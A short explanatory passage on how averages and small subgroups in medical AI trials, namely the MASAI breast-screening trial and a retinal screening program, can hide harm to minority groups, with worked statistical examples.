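An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose the program in MASAI had doubled the rate of interval cancers among 2% of women, perhaps those with an unusual kind of breast tissue. Each half of the trial would have contained about 1,060 of these women, and with standard screening about two of them would have had interval cancers. Doubling that number would have added two cancers to the AI group's 82, an increase too small for anyone to notice.

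Researchers can compare subgroups, but they rarely have enough patients to detect any but large differences. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on the retinal program's sensitivity. If Black participants made up the same share of those with the disease as of the whole trial, about 56 Black participants had the disease, and a sensitivity measured on 56 people has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. To detect a smaller difference, researchers would have to choose the subgroup in advance and recruit many more people from it.
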